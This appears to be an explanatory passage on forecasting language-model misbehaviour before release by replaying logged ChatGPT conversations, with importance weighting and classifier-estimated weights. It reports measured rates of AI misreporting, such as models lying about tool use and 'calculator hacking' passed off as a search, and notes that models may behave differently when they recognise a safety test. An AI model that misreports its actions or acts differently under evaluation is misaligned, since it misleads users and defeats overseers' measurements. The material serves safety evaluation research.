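A developer with logs of real conversations can take prompts from them instead of inventing a distribution of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from an earlier model. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader labels these replies, and the frequency of each kind of misbehaviour among them is the forecast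 of its frequency in deployment.

The new reply is on-policy, but in a multi-turn conversation the prefix is off-policy, because the old model wrote the earlier replies and the user's later messages responded to them. Suppose the old model accepts a dubious premise in 20% of its first replies, and the new model does so in 5%. The new model misbehaves in 10% of second replies if the first reply accepted the premise, and in 1% otherwise. Replay gives a misbehavior rate of 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%, while the true rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%.

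In principle, a developer could correct this by weighting each prefix by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the earlier replies. Those replies can be thousands of tokens long, so the weights would usually be too uneven to use. The first reply in a conversation needs no correction because no model reply precedes it.

The study covered four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made from GPT-5.2's conversations, with the rates after release, all per 100,000 replies.

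| Behaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search.

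Replay was most useful for behaviours whose rates changed. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

Replay did not beat the simplest baseline overall, which was to assume that every rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level. For GPT-5.4, the two did about equally well on the study's preregistered score (p = 0.66). Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

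The comparison with OpenAI's usual test is also less secure than its p-value of 0.047 suggests. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts before the release, then improved the software and filed new ones before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the baselines, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts filed before the release did not significantly beat either baseline.

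### Sources of error and the limit of resolution

To find out how much the off-policy prefixes mattered, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because these prefixes were on-policy, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software or chance. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this.

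This is encouraging for replay, but the models were neighbouring releases from one family. Users could make different requests of a model with new abilities, which would change the prefixes much more. Even with the same model, many rates varied more from week to week than between releases, so recent logs are probably the best choice.

Replay also seems to avoid the common problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a safety test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

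The rates of rare behaviours still can't be estimated this way. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.2's deployment supplied about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would appear about once on average. The forecast for extremist content was probably based on only two or three replies.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it with weights. This is importance sampling over prompts, and it needs no logprobs because the developer chooses the sampling rates. Suppose a filter marks 100,000 of the 10 million conversations in a log as risky. The developer replays 50,000 of the risky ones, each with a weight of 2, and 50,000 of the others, each with a weight of 198. If 25 of the risky conversations and none of the others lead to the behaviour, the estimated rate is 25 × 2 / 10 million, or 5 in a million. At that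 rate, replaying 100,000 conversations chosen at random would produce the behaviour 0.5 times on average.

If no events appear in 50,000 ordinary conversations, the rate among such conversations could still be as high as about 60 in a million. Oversampling gives a good estimate for the risky group, but the estimate of the total is reliable only if the filter misses very few events.

Researchers without private data can try the same approach with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent logs. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They are still useful for finding large differences between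 models.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

Sometimes there are many responses from both policies but few scores, for example because people have rated only the old model's responses. Importance weights would make it possible to reuse those ratings to evaluate the new model, and a classifier can estimate the weights from text alone.

We collect equal numbers of responses from π and μ to the same prompts, then train a classifier to estimate d(x, y), the probability that response y came from π. In the mixed data, the expected share of copies of y that came from π is π(y|x) / (π(y|x) + μ(y|x)). A perfect classifier would return exactly this share, so

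d / (1 − d) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

In the A/B/C example, π gives C a probability of 0.10 and μ gives it 0.01, so d is 0.10/0.11 = 0.909 and d/(1 − d) is 0.909/0.091 = 10, the correct weight. For A, d is 0.357 and the weight is 0.56. If the data contain k times as many responses from π as from μ, the weight is that ratio divided by k.

The method works only when the classification task is difficult. The table assumes normal log-weights, as in earlier sections, and a perfect classifier.

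| KL(π‖μ) in nats | Accuracy of the classifier | Effective fraction of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 1.8% |
| 4.5 | 93% | 0.01% |
| 18 | 99.9% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

When the classifier is right 84% of the time, even exact weights would give 1,000 responses an effective sample size of only about 18. A real classifier also makes errors, which matter most when d is close to 0 or 1. For example, raising d from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight from 99 to 999. If the training responses are perfectly separable, a flexible classifier can push d almost to 0 or 1 for all of them, so the weights approach zero or infinity.

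Hiding irrelevant differences from the classifier can improve the estimate. Suppose the old model always uses bullet points and the new one never does. The true weight of every old response is then zero, so even a perfect classifier can't produce a usable estimate. If we remove the formatting first, the classifier estimates the ratio for the remaining text, which may be close to 1. This gives the right average if formatting doesn't affect the ratings of responses with the same remaining text. If raters prefer bullet points, the estimate will be too high.

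A classifier's failure to tell two sets of responses apart is weak evidence that they are the same. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5.4-based judge to check simulated tool use in coding tasks, where a second model generates the tools' replies. The judge was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same transcript and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had access to the original transcript, the code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

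But rare differences hardly affect such a test. If two policies are identical except that one misbehaves in 1% of its responses and the other never does, even a perfect judge would identify the source of a pair correctly only 50.5% of the time.
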